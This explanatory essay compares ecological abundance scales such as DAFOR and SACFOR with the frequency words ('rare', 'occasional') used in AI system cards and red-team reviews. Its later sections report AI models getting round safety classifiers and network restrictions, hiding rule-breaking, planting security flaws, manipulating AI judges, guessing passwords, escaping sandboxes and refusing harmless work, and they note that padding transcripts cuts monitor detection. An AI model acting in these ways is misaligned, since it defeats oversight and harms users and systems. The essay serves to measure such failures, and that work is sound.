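# Rating scales or counts: estimating how often rare AI failures occur in red-team reviews

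## What are DAFOR and ACFOR, and why compare them with reports of AI failures?

DAFOR and ACFOR are five-step word scales that ecologists use to record how common a species is at a site. DAFOR stands for dominant, abundant, frequent, occasional and rare, and ACFOR stands for abundant, common, frequent, occasional and rare. An observer surveys the site and writes one letter beside the name of each species. People who test AI models use similar words for how often a model misbehaves, sometimes with a number attached. No AI developer appears to use DAFOR or ACFOR by name, so the comparison is an analogy, but it is useful because ecologists have worked with such scales for decades and have written a good deal about their limits. The practical question is whether anyone can estimate how often a failure happens from a word like "rare", and what information must accompany the word to make that possible.

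Andrews's *Dominant, Abundant, Frequent, Occasional or Rare* describes a survey of three fields on a farm at Curry Rivel in Somerset. The botanists found two bee orchids in the upper part of one field, and Andrews lists them under "Rare Species". A tester who spends a week trying to make a new AI model misbehave, and sees it delete a file without permission a few times, might also write "rare" beside that behaviour.

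A reader of the orchid entry can infer that botanists searched a particular field and found exactly two plants, and anyone who doubts it can go and look while the orchids are in flower. The tester's word shows only that the deletion happened, and that the tester saw it less often than whatever they rated "occasional". It could have happened once in fifty attempts or once in fifty thousand. If the model carries out a million tasks a day, and those tasks resemble the test, the first rate means 20,000 deletions a day and the second means 20.

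### Letters, percentages and the word "locally"

Some versions of DAFOR attach numbers to the letters. Andrews reproduces a set based on cover, the share of the ground that a species occupies: dominant means more than 75%, abundant 51 to 75%, frequent 26 to 50%, occasional 11 to 25%, and rare 1 to 10%. The two orchids would fall below even the rare category, since two plants cover far less than 1% of a meadow. Andrews also calls the scale inherently subjective, and the group had a lively debate about some of the letters.

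Other users apply no thresholds. In the Dorset Flora Group's *Helpful Recording Notes* (2015), the five words "have their ordinary meaning". The notes describe roughly how the ratings are usually spread at a site. Most species are occasional, only one or two can be dominant, and only a few can be abundant or frequent, because plants compete for a fixed area. AI testing has no equivalent limit, since a model can show twenty kinds of failure and show all of them often.

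A third version replaces the overall impression with a tally. On one recording form for English grassland, the surveyor stops twenty times along a walk and counts the stops where a feature occurs. One to four stops count as rare, five to eight as occasional, and nine or more as frequent. "Rare" on this form can therefore mean a fifth of all stops, which is twice the upper limit in Andrews's table, although the two figures measure different things.

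Many plants grow in patches, which a single letter for a whole field describes badly. Recorders therefore add the qualifier "locally". A species that is sparse across the site but dense in one corner is recorded as "locally abundant" or "locally frequent". The Somerset group also used compound codes such as OLA, for "occasional, locally abundant", which it gave to a grass called creeping bent in part of one field. At least one member of the group was not allowed to use such codes in her daily work.

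The qualifier matters because a rating always refers to some area, whether or not the recorder writes the area down. BSBI (2023), the botanical society for Britain and Ireland, gives an example in its guidance on entering records. If a 2 km by 2 km square contains one small bluebell wood, a recorder might enter bluebell as rare for the square. A recorder who gives the exact position of the same wood might enter it as abundant. Neither is wrong, because the two ratings refer to different areas.

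AI failures can be patchy in the same way. Suppose a model almost never invents a source in ordinary conversation but does so in most sessions that involve a long legal document. "Rare" would be accurate for all sessions together but would mislead a law firm. "Rare, locally frequent" would be more useful to the firm, provided the tester also said which kind of session the failures were concentrated in.

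Conservationists also use "rare" to describe species found in few places. The Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC) calls a marine species "nationally rare" if it occurs in no more than eight of the ten-kilometre squares that contain sea within three miles of the coast of Great Britain, which is 0.5% of them. Such a species can still be superabundant on the one reef where it lives.

### From the seashore to SACFOR

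Marine biologists did much of the work of assigning numbers to the letters. In the 1930s, E. Fischer-Piette used scales of this kind to trace the ranges of seashore species. In 1954, A. J. Southward and D. J. Crisp introduced a logarithmic scale, in which each class is a multiple of the class below, for surveying shores in many places quickly. They were interested in geography. *Fluctuations in the distribution and abundance of inter tidal barnacles*, for instance, maps two species of barnacle across Europe by sorting the observations into three classes of numerical abundance.

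The 1954 scale probably grew into ACFOR, which dates from Crisp and Southward (1958), *The distribution of intertidal organisms along the coasts of the English Channel*. The survey covered the French coast, the English coast and the Channel Islands. According to Crisp and Southward (1957), *Intertidal organisms along the English and French coasts of the Channel*, it aimed to find out where the common animals of rocky shores lived and in what numbers, and to relate the pattern to the physical environment. One letter per species per shore suits those aims well, because the map has to show the stretch of coast along which a species goes from abundant to absent, and an error of one class at one headland does little harm.

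ACFOR later spread into teaching. The Field Studies Council, which runs field courses, adds an N for "none" so that students can compare sites where a plant is missing. It also warns that ACFOR data are often biased, because many investigators over-estimate plants in flower and under-estimate inconspicuous ones.

The extended version, SACFOR, adds an S for superabundant. It comes from the Marine Nature Conservation Review, which the Nature Conservancy Council began in 1987 to describe the habitats and species of the coasts and inshore seabed of Great Britain. Hiscock (1996), in *Marine Nature Conservation Review*, explains that the programme developed the scale to cover every kind of plant and animal its surveyors met, and that it replaced the scales in use until then from 1990. SACFOR became widely used, and by March 2017 one national database held 1,874 surveys that used it, with well over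 a million observations.

Surveyors used letters mainly because they were quick to record. The Review had many tens of thousands of square kilometres of shore and seabed to consider. Its surveyors worked the rocky shores at low water on the best spring tides, and a pair could sometimes cover two shores on one tide by following the ebb down the first and the rising water up the second. Divers on compressed air could go no deeper than 50 metres, and some dives had to wait for slack water. According to Hiscock, a team might spend five to ten minutes on a habitat high on the shore and more than half an hour on a rich rock face under water. The team stopped when it had searched the habitat thoroughly and rated every conspicuous species. The scale required no equipment beyond the boats, diving gear and cameras that the surveys already needed, which made it practical for divers.

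On land, the number of sites created pressure to use quick methods. Robertson and Jefferson (2000), in *Monitoring the condition of lowland grassland SSSIs*, report that England had more than 4,000 Sites of Special Scientific Interest, its legally protected wildlife sites, covering over a million hectares in total. English Nature, the government's conservation agency at the time, therefore used rapid assessments for most sites and detailed monitoring at a small proportion to support those assessments.

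*SACFOR abundance scale used for both littoral and sublittoral taxa* (Hiscock, 1996) sets out the thresholds in a table with six columns. Two are for cover, depending on how a species grows, and four are for density, depending on the size of the individual. Three of these columns are enough to show how the scale is designed.

| Class | Cover: crusts and meadows | Density: individuals under 1 cm | Density: individuals over 15 cm |
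|---|---|---|---|
| Superabundant | over 80% | over 10,000 per m² | 10–99 per m² |
| Abundant | 40–79% | 1,000–9,999 per m² | 1–9 per m² |
| Common | 20–39% | 100–999 per m² | 1–9 per 10 m² |
| Frequent | 10–19% | 10–99 per m² | 1–9 per 100 m² |
| Occasional | 5–9% | 1–9 per m² | 1–9 per 1,000 m² |
| Rare | 1–5% | 1–9 per 10 m² | under 1 per 1,000 m² |

The cover classes roughly double from one step to the next, while the density classes rise tenfold. The two density columns differ because the classes depend on the creature's size. *Converting SACFOR data for statistical analysis* gives the tiny tube worm *Spirorbis* as an example of the smallest size group and the sea fan *Eunicella* as an example of the largest. At one to nine per square metre, the worm is occasional and the sea fan is abundant. The lowest density at which the worm is classed as "rare" is a hundred times the highest density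 at which the sea fan is. Each letter therefore expresses abundance relative to the density the scale treats as normal for that kind of creature.

A tester can easily make the same adjustment without a table, for example by seeing one leaked password in a thousand runs as alarmingly frequent but one clumsy sentence in a thousand as rare. Hiscock's columns show the adjustment, so a reader can undo it.

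DAFOR, ACFOR and SACFOR are ordinal scales, meaning that their categories have an order but no fixed distance between them. "Occasional" is more than "rare", but the letters alone do not show how much more, so ordinary arithmetic does not work on them. For example, if a small animal is superabundant on one shore and rare on another, the midpoint between the two letters is the border between frequent and common, about 100 per square metre. The real average is at least 5,000 per square metre, which is abundant or higher. A reader can convert a SACFOR letter back to a range because the scale's categories are anchored, meaning that each has a stated numerical range in a stated unit. The Dorset words are unanchored, so a reader has to guess the numbers.

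### Failure rates and the terms of AI testing

In AI testing, the ratings come from a red-team review, in which people or programs try to make a model fail and report what they found. A developer may publish the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. Before anyone can estimate how often a model failed, a grader, which can be a person or a model, has to decide which outputs count as failures.

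The quantity that a safety reader usually wants is the failure rate. It is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, under stated conditions:

failure rate = failures ÷ opportunities

The denominator is the unit in which a tester counts opportunities for failure. It might be attempts, scenarios, completions (single outputs of the model) or whole conversations, and the choice can greatly change the failure rate. For example, a team might run each of 40 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts, and see 30 failures, all in the same scenario. The failure rate is then 1.5% of attempts (30 in 2,000), but 2.5% of scenarios had at least one failure (1 in 40), and the model failed in 60% of the runs of the one bad scenario (30 in 50). All three figures are correct but have different denominators, much as the figure for bluebells depends on whether it describes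 the large square or the wood. The result also depends on the grader. A stricter grader who also counted ten borderline outputs would raise the first figure from 1.5% to 2%.

The analogy with ecology is limited because a failure rate is a share of occasions, while abundance scales measure organisms in an area. An abundance scale, according to MarLIN's *Identifying species and ecosystem sensitivities*, describes organisms either as numbers per unit area or as percentage cover. The first has no natural ceiling, and the second is a share of a surface. Failures are also events, so they can't be recounted the way organisms can. A surveyor can return to a meadow and count the same orchids again, but a tester who repeats a prompt gets a fresh output, which may or may not fail. The grassland form with its twenty stops comes closest to a failure rate, since it divides the number of stops where something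 occurred by the number where it could have occurred, but the surveyor is still sampling places.

The analogy therefore holds for the act of rating, since in both cases an observer reduces an impression of quantity to one of a few ordered words. But the things being rated differ, so the ecological thresholds cannot be applied directly to AI failures. Under Andrews's percentages, a model that failed in one attempt out of ten would still count as "rare".

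Some of the recording practices used with these letter scales also suit reports of AI failures. Hiscock's scheme has a separate code, P for "present", for species that turn up incidentally in a sample and can't be given a meaningful abundance. A tester who stumbles on a single failure while looking for something else is in the same position, and "present" would be a more accurate entry than "rare". The Dorset Flora Group asks recorders to note the time they spent on site, as a measure of effort. For the county's scarcer plants, where a letter isn't enough, it also asks for a count, or an estimate if counting is too hard. Its sample entries include "2 plants", "3 plants" and one "not found", which notes that the recorder searched for 30 minutes within 100 metres of the grid reference. BSBI likewise asks that every record of an absence state the area searched and the reason for thinking the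 plant is not there.

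## What do "rare" and "occasional" mean in published reports on AI models?

Recent system cards often give a percentage alongside the word "rare". The clearest examples are in four system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 for its Claude models. The April card covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. The card for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. In September, Anthropic published one card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and another for Claude Opus 5.5.

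Most of the percentages come from Anthropic staff using new models for their own work before release. An automated monitor, also a Claude model, checks the records of that use for misbehaviour, and each percentage is the share of completions in which it found a given behaviour. A few other figures come from training, where the unit is an episode, meaning one attempt by the model at a training task.

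| Card | Word | Behaviour | Number | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | "rare" | getting round restrictions to finish a task | under 0.01% | monitored completions |
| | "rare" | starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | under 0.01% | monitored completions |
| | "a few rare instances" | breaking a rule and trying to hide it | under 0.001% | interactions in internal testing |
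| | "very rare" | clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% | monitored completions |
| | "very rare" | putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | under 0.0002% | monitored completions |
| | "very rare" | trying to manipulate an AI judge | fewer than 10 instances | none |
| | "occasionally" and "rare" | trying to get round network restrictions in training | about 0.05% | training episodes |
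| | "occasional" | reasoning about a grader without writing it down | "a small number" | none |
| | "scattered" | refusing reasonable research tasks | none | none |
| Opus 5, July | "occasional", "some" and "rare" | getting round safety classifiers or network restrictions | under 0.01% | monitored completions |
| | "rare" | misleading the user about how it reached an answer | under 0.01% | monitored completions |
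| | "very rare" | trying to enter a service by illegitimate means | none of its own | none |
| Fable 5.1, September | "rare" | working round safety classifiers | under 0.01% | monitored completions |
| | "very rare" | preparing to launch agents with permission checks switched off | under 0.001% | monitored completions |
| | "very rare" | erratic but fairly harmless acts | under 0.001% | monitored completions |
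| Opus 5.5, September | "rarely" | refusing harmless requests | none in the summary | none |

Many of these words come with an upper limit on the observed rate, which makes them more informative than an unanchored DAFOR letter. For example, "rare" beside "less than 0.01% of completions" means that the monitor found the behaviour in fewer than one completion in 10,000.

### How much the ceilings settle

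In the monitoring sections of the cards, Anthropic's ceiling for "rare" stayed the same from April to September, but its ceiling for "very rare" rose from 0.0002% (one completion in 500,000) to 0.001% (one in 100,000). In April, Anthropic had used that higher figure for "a few rare instances". Anthropic therefore seems to choose a word and a ceiling for each finding, and the words do not form a fixed scale like SACFOR.

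The change does not show that very rare failures became five times as common, because a behaviour that turned up once in a million completions would fall under both ceilings. Unlike most SACFOR classes, a class defined only by a ceiling has no lower limit, so everything that qualifies as "very rare" on these figures also qualifies as "rare". Two behaviours that both occur in "less than 0.01%" of completions could differ in frequency by a factor of a hundred.

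The September figures show how loose a ceiling can be. Anthropic first gives under 0.01% for all the cases in which Fable 5.1 got round a restriction. It then gives the same ceiling for each of several kinds of case, including working round safety classifiers (programs that screen for risky content or actions) and rewording commands to get past a faulty security check. If these two kinds do not overlap and together stay under 0.01%, at least one of them must be under 0.005%, so its ceiling is at least twice as high as it needs to be.

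### Completions, episodes and login screens

The table's denominators also differ, which makes some comparisons misleading. In training, Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The first figure is five times the ceiling for "rare" in monitored use, but that ceiling is a percentage of completions, and an episode can contain many completions. If an average episode had 50 and each attempt took up one, 0.05% of episodes would be 0.001% of completions, a tenth of the ceiling.

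Anthropic puts the rate of cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview at no more than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing and no more than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. The second limit is ten times lower, but readers cannot convert one figure into the other without a definition of an interaction. Anthropic adds that the rate might be higher where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious to the model.

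In July and September, the "monitored completions" included test runs as well as ordinary work by staff. Several of Opus 5's attempts to reach blocked websites happened during tests. If a company ran fewer such tests the next month, the percentage could fall without any change in the model.

Attempts to get past a login show how much a rate can depend on the situation. In July, Anthropic described "very rare" attempts by Opus 5 to enter a service illegitimately. In its example, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service during a test and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In September, Anthropic reported an experiment on this situation, in which models had to complete tasks on a computer desktop but met a login screen and had no login details. All of the company's production models tried to guess the details in every run.

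These two findings are compatible. Models working inside a company probably seldom reach a login screen without the means to log in, so a behaviour that is almost certain in that situation can still be very rare among all completions. A plant recorder would write "rare, locally abundant". Training data from the same card show a similar contrast. A classifier that flagged only clear misuse of credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments, but flagged it in 0.43% of episodes across the full mix. That is more than forty times the usual ceiling for "rare", although this rate is also per episode.

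### One behaviour under several words

The July card uses three different words for how often one behaviour occurs. In the executive summary, Anthropic calls attempts by Opus 5 to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions "occasional". The list of key findings mentions "some" attempts, and the detailed account of monitoring reports "rare instances", in under 0.01% of completions. On a DAFOR form, "occasional" and "rare" are separate entries, so a surveyor could not record both for the same observation.

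The labels seem to differ because each passage uses them to rank two behaviours against each other. The summary describes "occasional" attempts, then "rarer cases" of trying to enter a service illegitimately. The detailed account calls the same two behaviours "rare" and "very rare". Such words are often adequate for ranking two behaviours within a paragraph, but much less useful for comparing paragraphs or documents. The summary also includes the 0.01% ceiling, so a careful reader can see that only the wording differs. A news report that repeated only "occasional" would leave out the ceiling.

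Anthropic's April report uses "occasionally" in an entry for something "very rare". When users asked earlier versions of Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software, the model would "occasionally" insert flaws and present them as if they had already been there. Anthropic lists this under clear dishonesty, with a maximum rate of 0.0002% of completions. Both words can be correct because they refer to different totals. Suppose one completion in 10,000 came from a search for security flaws, and the model planted a flaw in 1% of those. The rate over all completions would be 0.0001%, half the maximum. A security firm that used the model only for such searches would see a rate of 1%.

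Both words also appear in the account of network restrictions in training, in neighbouring sentences. The model "occasionally" got round the restrictions, and the behaviour was "rare", with attempts in about 0.05% of episodes. Without the percentage, a reader who took the two words as different points on a frequency scale would not know which one applied.

### Words with no number

In the April card, Anthropic uses "scattered" when summarising informal feedback from its staff. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview produced "scattered" refusals of reasonable research tasks, and there were scattered reports that the model put too much effort into writing notes as it neared the limit of the text it could hold in memory. There were "frequent concerns", however, about dense, jargon-filled writing. All these problems had largely improved in the final version.

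Such words describe how often people complained, which can be quite different from how often the model failed. Every user sees a bad writing style, and many will mention it. Users may not notice when a model invents part of its input, and those who do may correct the error and carry on. The Field Studies Council warns that students over-estimate plants in flower, and user reports similarly over-represent conspicuous faults. Developers can use this feedback to decide what to investigate, but nobody can convert "scattered" into a failure rate.

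Anthropic writes in both September summaries that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "rarely" refused harmless requests, but gives no number in either. Readers would be unwise to borrow the 0.01% from the monitoring results. An unnecessary refusal is an annoyance, so someone might reasonably call a rate of 0.5% "rare", although that is fifty times the ceiling for "rare" attempts to get round a restriction.

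Some uses of "rare" accompany scores. For the July card, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions in which one model probed Opus 5 in simulated scenarios and another model scored its behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic writes that cases of harmful sexual content, one of these dimensions, "remain rare" in absolute terms. The published result is an average score, and a lower score can reflect either fewer cases or milder ones. Anthropic also says that the scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the testers chose, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models. Readers therefore cannot use the scores to work out what rate "rare" refers to.

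Anthropic has also used scores to calculate a percentage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge rated each test transcript from 1 to 10, using evidence from the model's internal activity. A 1 meant no sign of awareness, 2 to 5 meant weak evidence or awareness unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more meant awareness connected to a concrete choice. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Opus 5.

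The 43% figure is more informative than an average because its unit is clear and the boundary has a stated meaning, but it measures something narrower than its name suggests. A model that recognised the test but didn't act on it would score 5 or lower and be left out of the 43%. That is one reason to accept cheema's complaint that the overall prevalence of evaluation awareness remains unclear.

### The count and the number of items examined

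Even a clearly labelled upper limit doesn't give the number of failures. If a monitor examined 20 million completions and found a behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of them, the count could be anything from 1 to 1,999. A single case might be due to one employee's unusual set-up, while well over a thousand would suggest that the behaviour is a regular response to some common situation, which a developer would want to identify.

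The ceilings also appear without the total number of completions, although a reader can sometimes work out a minimum. If the monitor found at least one case of clear dishonesty, and such cases made up less than one completion in 500,000, it must have examined more than 500,000 completions. This minimum assumes that the percentage is a simple share of the completions the monitor examined. To calculate whether there were enough completions to support a given ceiling, the reader needs the total.

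Some reports give a count without an exact denominator. In April, Anthropic reported fewer than ten cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to plant instructions for an AI judge in its submission after the judge had repeatedly rejected its work. It also reported "a few dozen" significant incidents in internal use overall. In September, Anthropic described an outside partner's test in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, in "one of thousands of trials". That rate would be 0.05% if there were 2,000 trials and about 0.01% if there were 9,000.

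OpenAI has published a result with the opposite gap, giving the number of tasks but not the number of flags. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as another of its models, Sol. That ratio fits 10 flags against 20 as well as 1,000 against 2,000. Astra's rate would be about 0.02% of tasks in the first case and nearly 2% in the second. The ratio may be enough for choosing between the two models, but deciding how many people should check Astra's work requires the rate.

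### The monitor's mistakes

A percentage from an automated monitor also depends on what the monitor misses and what it flags by mistake. Anthropic described its two monitors in a separate risk assessment of Mythos Preview. The first read all the model's outputs, including its written reasoning, from the most common internal tools. The second read prompts as well as outputs. It covered a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the model took actions through those tools, a 0.2% sample of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor had flagged. Further software then removed common false alarms and passed the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week.

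The sampling affects the meaning of a count. In the stream with 0.2% coverage, each case that the monitor finds by sampling represents about 500 exchanges. A percentage that combined the streams without adjusting for coverage would underweight the less common tools.

Anthropic also tested how many bad transcripts the monitors caught, and the results varied widely with the material. The first monitor flagged 72% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned its way towards harmful actions. The later version of the second monitor flagged all of the artificial transcripts with dangerous behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had collected because of reckless behaviour or security risk. In one benchmark it caught 87% of the bad transcripts. When the testers added long stretches of harmless text before and after the bad part, it caught 32%, and an earlier version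 caught 5%. Anthropic considers the padded test less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times over a single transcript.

These figures allow a rough correction. If false alarms are left aside, the true rate is the reported rate divided by the share of failures that the monitor catches:

true rate ≈ reported rate ÷ share caught

If the monitor catches 72% of cases, a reported rate of 0.01% implies a true rate of about 0.014%, which is a small difference. If it catches 32%, the true rate is about 0.03%, and if it catches only 5%, the true rate is 0.2%, or one completion in 500. Nobody knows which catch rate applies to a particular behaviour in real use. The correction is probably small for clumsy, open attempts to get round a restriction, like those the monitor detected in April. It could be large for behaviour that the model disguised, which is most likely in the "clear dishonesty"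 category.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. The first monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, which is 120 times the ceiling for "rare", so any one "rare" behaviour accounts for fewer than one in a hundred of those flags. The published percentages depend heavily on how the later stages sorted the rest, and a slightly different rule for what counts as getting round a restriction could change them considerably.

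The September card does not include such error figures. For the monitoring system, Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which has a section on how it evaluated the monitors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the tests, but the word and the ceiling are in the card while the error rate is in the report, so anyone who quotes the card alone will leave out the error rate.

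### An example with both numbers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a more complete record of cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search for those transcripts had missed some others with internet access, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

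Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Readers have the count, the number of transcripts, the method and an admission of what the first search missed, so they don't need a word like "rare" or "occasional".

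The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower. The wider search included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so most of its transcripts probably offered little opportunity for this kind of failure. It is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar incidents. The first figure is much closer to the chance that a model breaks into a real system when a cybersecurity test is accidentally connected to the internet. Even that figure may be too low, because the 141,000 transcripts include all those in which a model could have had internet access, not only those in which it did.

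## Do different observers give the same rating?

Reviewers can disagree about individual items or about which word describes the total. Suppose a model deletes a temporary file that it created. One reviewer may count this as deleting a file without permission, while another may not. Two other reviewers might count the same 20 deletions in 10,000 transcripts, but one might call them "rare" and the other "occasional". Botanists have the same two problems when they identify a plant's species and then choose a letter for how abundant that species is in the field.

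Two reviewers can give the same rating but disagree about which transcripts contain failures. Suppose each flags 20 of the 10,000 transcripts, but only 10 transcripts appear on both lists. Both reviewers will report a rate of 0.2%, and both may write "rare". Even if "rare" is defined numerically, someone has to compare the lists to find the disagreement.

### Trials at fixed points

Ecologists have studied such disagreements by having several people assess the same patch of ground. From 1996 to 2004, the monitoring team of the Countryside Council for Wales, then the government's conservation agency there, ran trials in which 8 to 20 observers assessed the same fixed points. *Minimising Observer Error* (Hurford, 2006) presents typical results, mostly as three observers' scores for each quadrat, a small marked square of vegetation. The observers ranged from university students to professional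 surveyors. Hurford left out one outlying set of results from each trial, so the published figures understate the spread.

In one trial, seven experienced surveyors estimated the percentage of ground covered by heather and its relatives at ten points on a bog. The highest estimate at a point was on average about 35 percentage points above the lowest, and at one of the ten points the gap was 65. Nobody could have confused these plants with anything else growing there, so the surveyors disagreed only about how much ground the plants covered.

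Other trials used the Domin scale, which has eleven classes, from a single plant to 91–100% cover. All three observers chose the same class in only 2 of 20 assessments, and in one of those the plant was absent. In half of the assessments, the scores differed by more than one class. For the bog moss in one quadrat, the observers' scores were 4, 6 and 8, which correspond to 5–10%, 26–33% and 51–75% cover. The professional ecologists agreed with each other no better than the students did.

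The same observers agreed far more often when the organisers asked the simpler question of whether cover was above or below 20%. All three gave the same answer in 18 of the 20 assessments. In separate trials, observers with about 30 minutes' training had to say whether a named species was present in a quadrat. They agreed in 58 of 60 cases, though many had little or no experience of recording plants.

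Part of this improvement comes from having fewer boundaries. If observers' estimates for a quadrat with 60% moss range from 40% to 80%, they all give the same answer to the 20% question, but their estimates fall into three Domin classes. When cover is close to a boundary, Hurford puts the chance that two observers choose the same class at no better than 50:50. However, the answer to the 20% question does not show how much moss there is.

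For a red-team review, these results support asking a narrow question about each transcript, such as whether the model deleted a file without being told to, and counting the transcripts where the answer is yes. Estimating frequency from an overall impression is closer to the Domin task. But the observers who reached 97% agreement were looking for a handful of species they had just learned to recognise. A reviewer looking for anything wrong in a transcript has a harder task, more like listing every plant in a field.

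### Trials of DAFOR, ACFOR and SACFOR

The Welsh results are for Domin, a scale related to the letter scales, so they are only indirect evidence about the letter scales themselves. Ecologists have tested three of those, DAFOR, ACFOR and SACFOR, more directly.

In the 1980s, a team at the Nature Conservancy Council asked 14 experienced grassland surveyors to list all the species in two fixed quadrats and rate them on a form of DAFOR. According to Hurford, the average surveyor found 63% of the recorded species in the one-metre-wide quadrat and 55% in the ten-metre-wide one. Ratings for bird's-foot trefoil, a fairly common, easily identified plant, ranged from absent to abundant. Leach and Doarks, who reported the trial in 1991, concluded that DAFOR could help a surveyor get to know a habitat but was probably of little value for monitoring it.

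Observers agreed more closely when using ACFOR, though under more favourable conditions. *Using historical data to detect temporal changes*, by Simkanin, Power and colleagues, describes a 2003 resurvey of 63 Irish shores that Southward and Crisp had surveyed in 1958. To find out how much of any change might be due to the observers, two teams of two rated the same four shores. All four observers were highly experienced, had trained together for two days and used a protocol that one of the original surveyors had helped to write. The teams' ratings still differed by more than one category 22% of the time. If the comparison covered all 27 species on all four shores, that is 24 of 108 pairs of ratings.

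A gap of that size is large in absolute terms. On the limpet scale, "abundant" means more than 50 per square metre and "frequent" means 1 to 10, so if two teams gave the same rocks those ratings, their estimates would differ at least fivefold. The abundance of 12 species seemed to have changed significantly since 1958, but for three of them the change was within the margin of observer error. Simkanin and colleagues add that observer differences may also have hidden real changes in some of the other 15 species.

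*Optimisation of Benthic Image Analysis Approaches* (Moore, van Rein and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which six analysts recorded the animals in 20 photographs of a reef north of Scotland. Each analyst used six methods, including SACFOR, on every photograph. Among the methods that covered the whole picture and every kind of animal, SACFOR gave the least consistent results. The analysts' records were on average 36% similar with SACFOR. When they instead counted the grid squares in which each animal appeared, their records were on average 40% similar with a grid of 25 squares and 41% with a grid of 100.

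All of these similarities are low, largely because the analysts had no common list of names. Some grouped sponges with other encrusting animals while others separated them, so their letter ratings often covered different things. The photographs were also a poor fit for SACFOR, which was designed for much larger areas of seabed. The trial is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how much agreement to expect from trained surveyors with a shared list.

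### How a scale can be both repeatable and subjective

The literature on SACFOR contains two claims that seem to conflict: that the scale is repeatable between users because its classes are broad, and that surveyors often apply it subjectively, so ratings vary between observers and even for one observer on different occasions. Simkanin and colleagues expected different people to choose the right ACFOR category because there are only six, including "not seen", and most have a numerical description. But they also warned that results can vary because each person decides where on the shore a species is most abundant, and rates it there.

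When classes are broad, observers can get slightly different measurements and still give the same rating. If one surveyor counts 200 small animals per square metre and another counts 400, both will write "common", because that class runs from 100 to 999. If two estimates always differ by a factor of two, and the true density is equally likely to fall anywhere within a tenfold class on a logarithmic scale, the estimates will fall in different classes about 30% of the time (log 2 ÷ log 10). SACFOR's cover classes only roughly double from one to the next, so the same twofold difference would nearly always put the estimates in different classes. The claim that broad classes help observers agree is therefore much stronger for counts than for cover.

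Broad classes help much less when observers measure different things. One surveyor may rate the densest patch of barnacles and another a typical stretch of rock, and the densities can easily differ a hundredfold. Two red-team reviewers have the same problem if one rates how often a failure occurs across all the transcripts and the other across only those where the model had access to files. Broad classes also can't help when a surveyor didn't notice the species at all.

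The photograph trial also shows that a scale's precision can be misleading. SACFOR was the most precise of the six methods but among the least consistent between analysts. Moore and colleagues suggest that it scored well on precision because they had converted its letters to numbers from 1 to 6, which leaves little room for variation. Low variation doesn't make a scale informative, since a scale with only one category would have no variation and give no information.

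Grouping estimates into classes does not necessarily make raters more consistent with each other. Bock, Gottwald and colleagues (2009) had 28 people estimate the percentage of diseased area on each of 200 citrus leaves. The correlation between raters was 0.75 for the percentages and 0.71 after these were converted to classes on a standard disease scale. The conversion removed detail and slightly reduced agreement.

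### Scarce species cause the most trouble

Observers disagree most about the scarcest species. Vittoz and Guisan (2007), in *How reliable is the monitoring of permanent vegetation plots?*, tested eight skilled botanists on alpine meadows in Switzerland. Some worked alone and some in pairs, and two of them estimated the same plots three times, three to seven days apart. The table shows the range that contained roughly the middle 80% of other estimates for each of three sizes of first estimate.

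| First estimate of cover | Different botanists, each working alone | The same botanist again | Different pairs of botanists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02–0.94% | 0.03–0.69% | 0.02–0.78% |
| 1% | 0.13–2.8% | 0.26–2.2% | 0.37–2.2% |
| 10% | 4.2–14.2% | 6.0–13.6% | 3.8–16.0% |

When one botanist estimated a species' cover at 10%, other botanists' estimates ranged over a factor of about three. At 0.1%, they ranged over a factor of nearly fifty. Repeat estimates by the same person varied somewhat less, but this is evidence only of consistency, not accuracy, since a person may overestimate every time. Working in pairs did not clearly improve the estimates.

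Pairs missed fewer species than botanists working alone. In four-square-metre subplots with open vegetation, 63% of the species appeared on every list made by a botanist working alone, and 83% appeared on every list made by a pair. The pairs worked on a different plot with similar plants. Most of the species that somebody overlooked covered less than 0.1% of the ground. Kercher, Frieswyk and Zedler (2003), in *Effects of sampling teams and estimation methods*, found the same pattern when two teams recorded the same plots. About 58% of the mismatches between their lists involved species with no more than 0.5% cover, and only 3% involved species with more than 8%.

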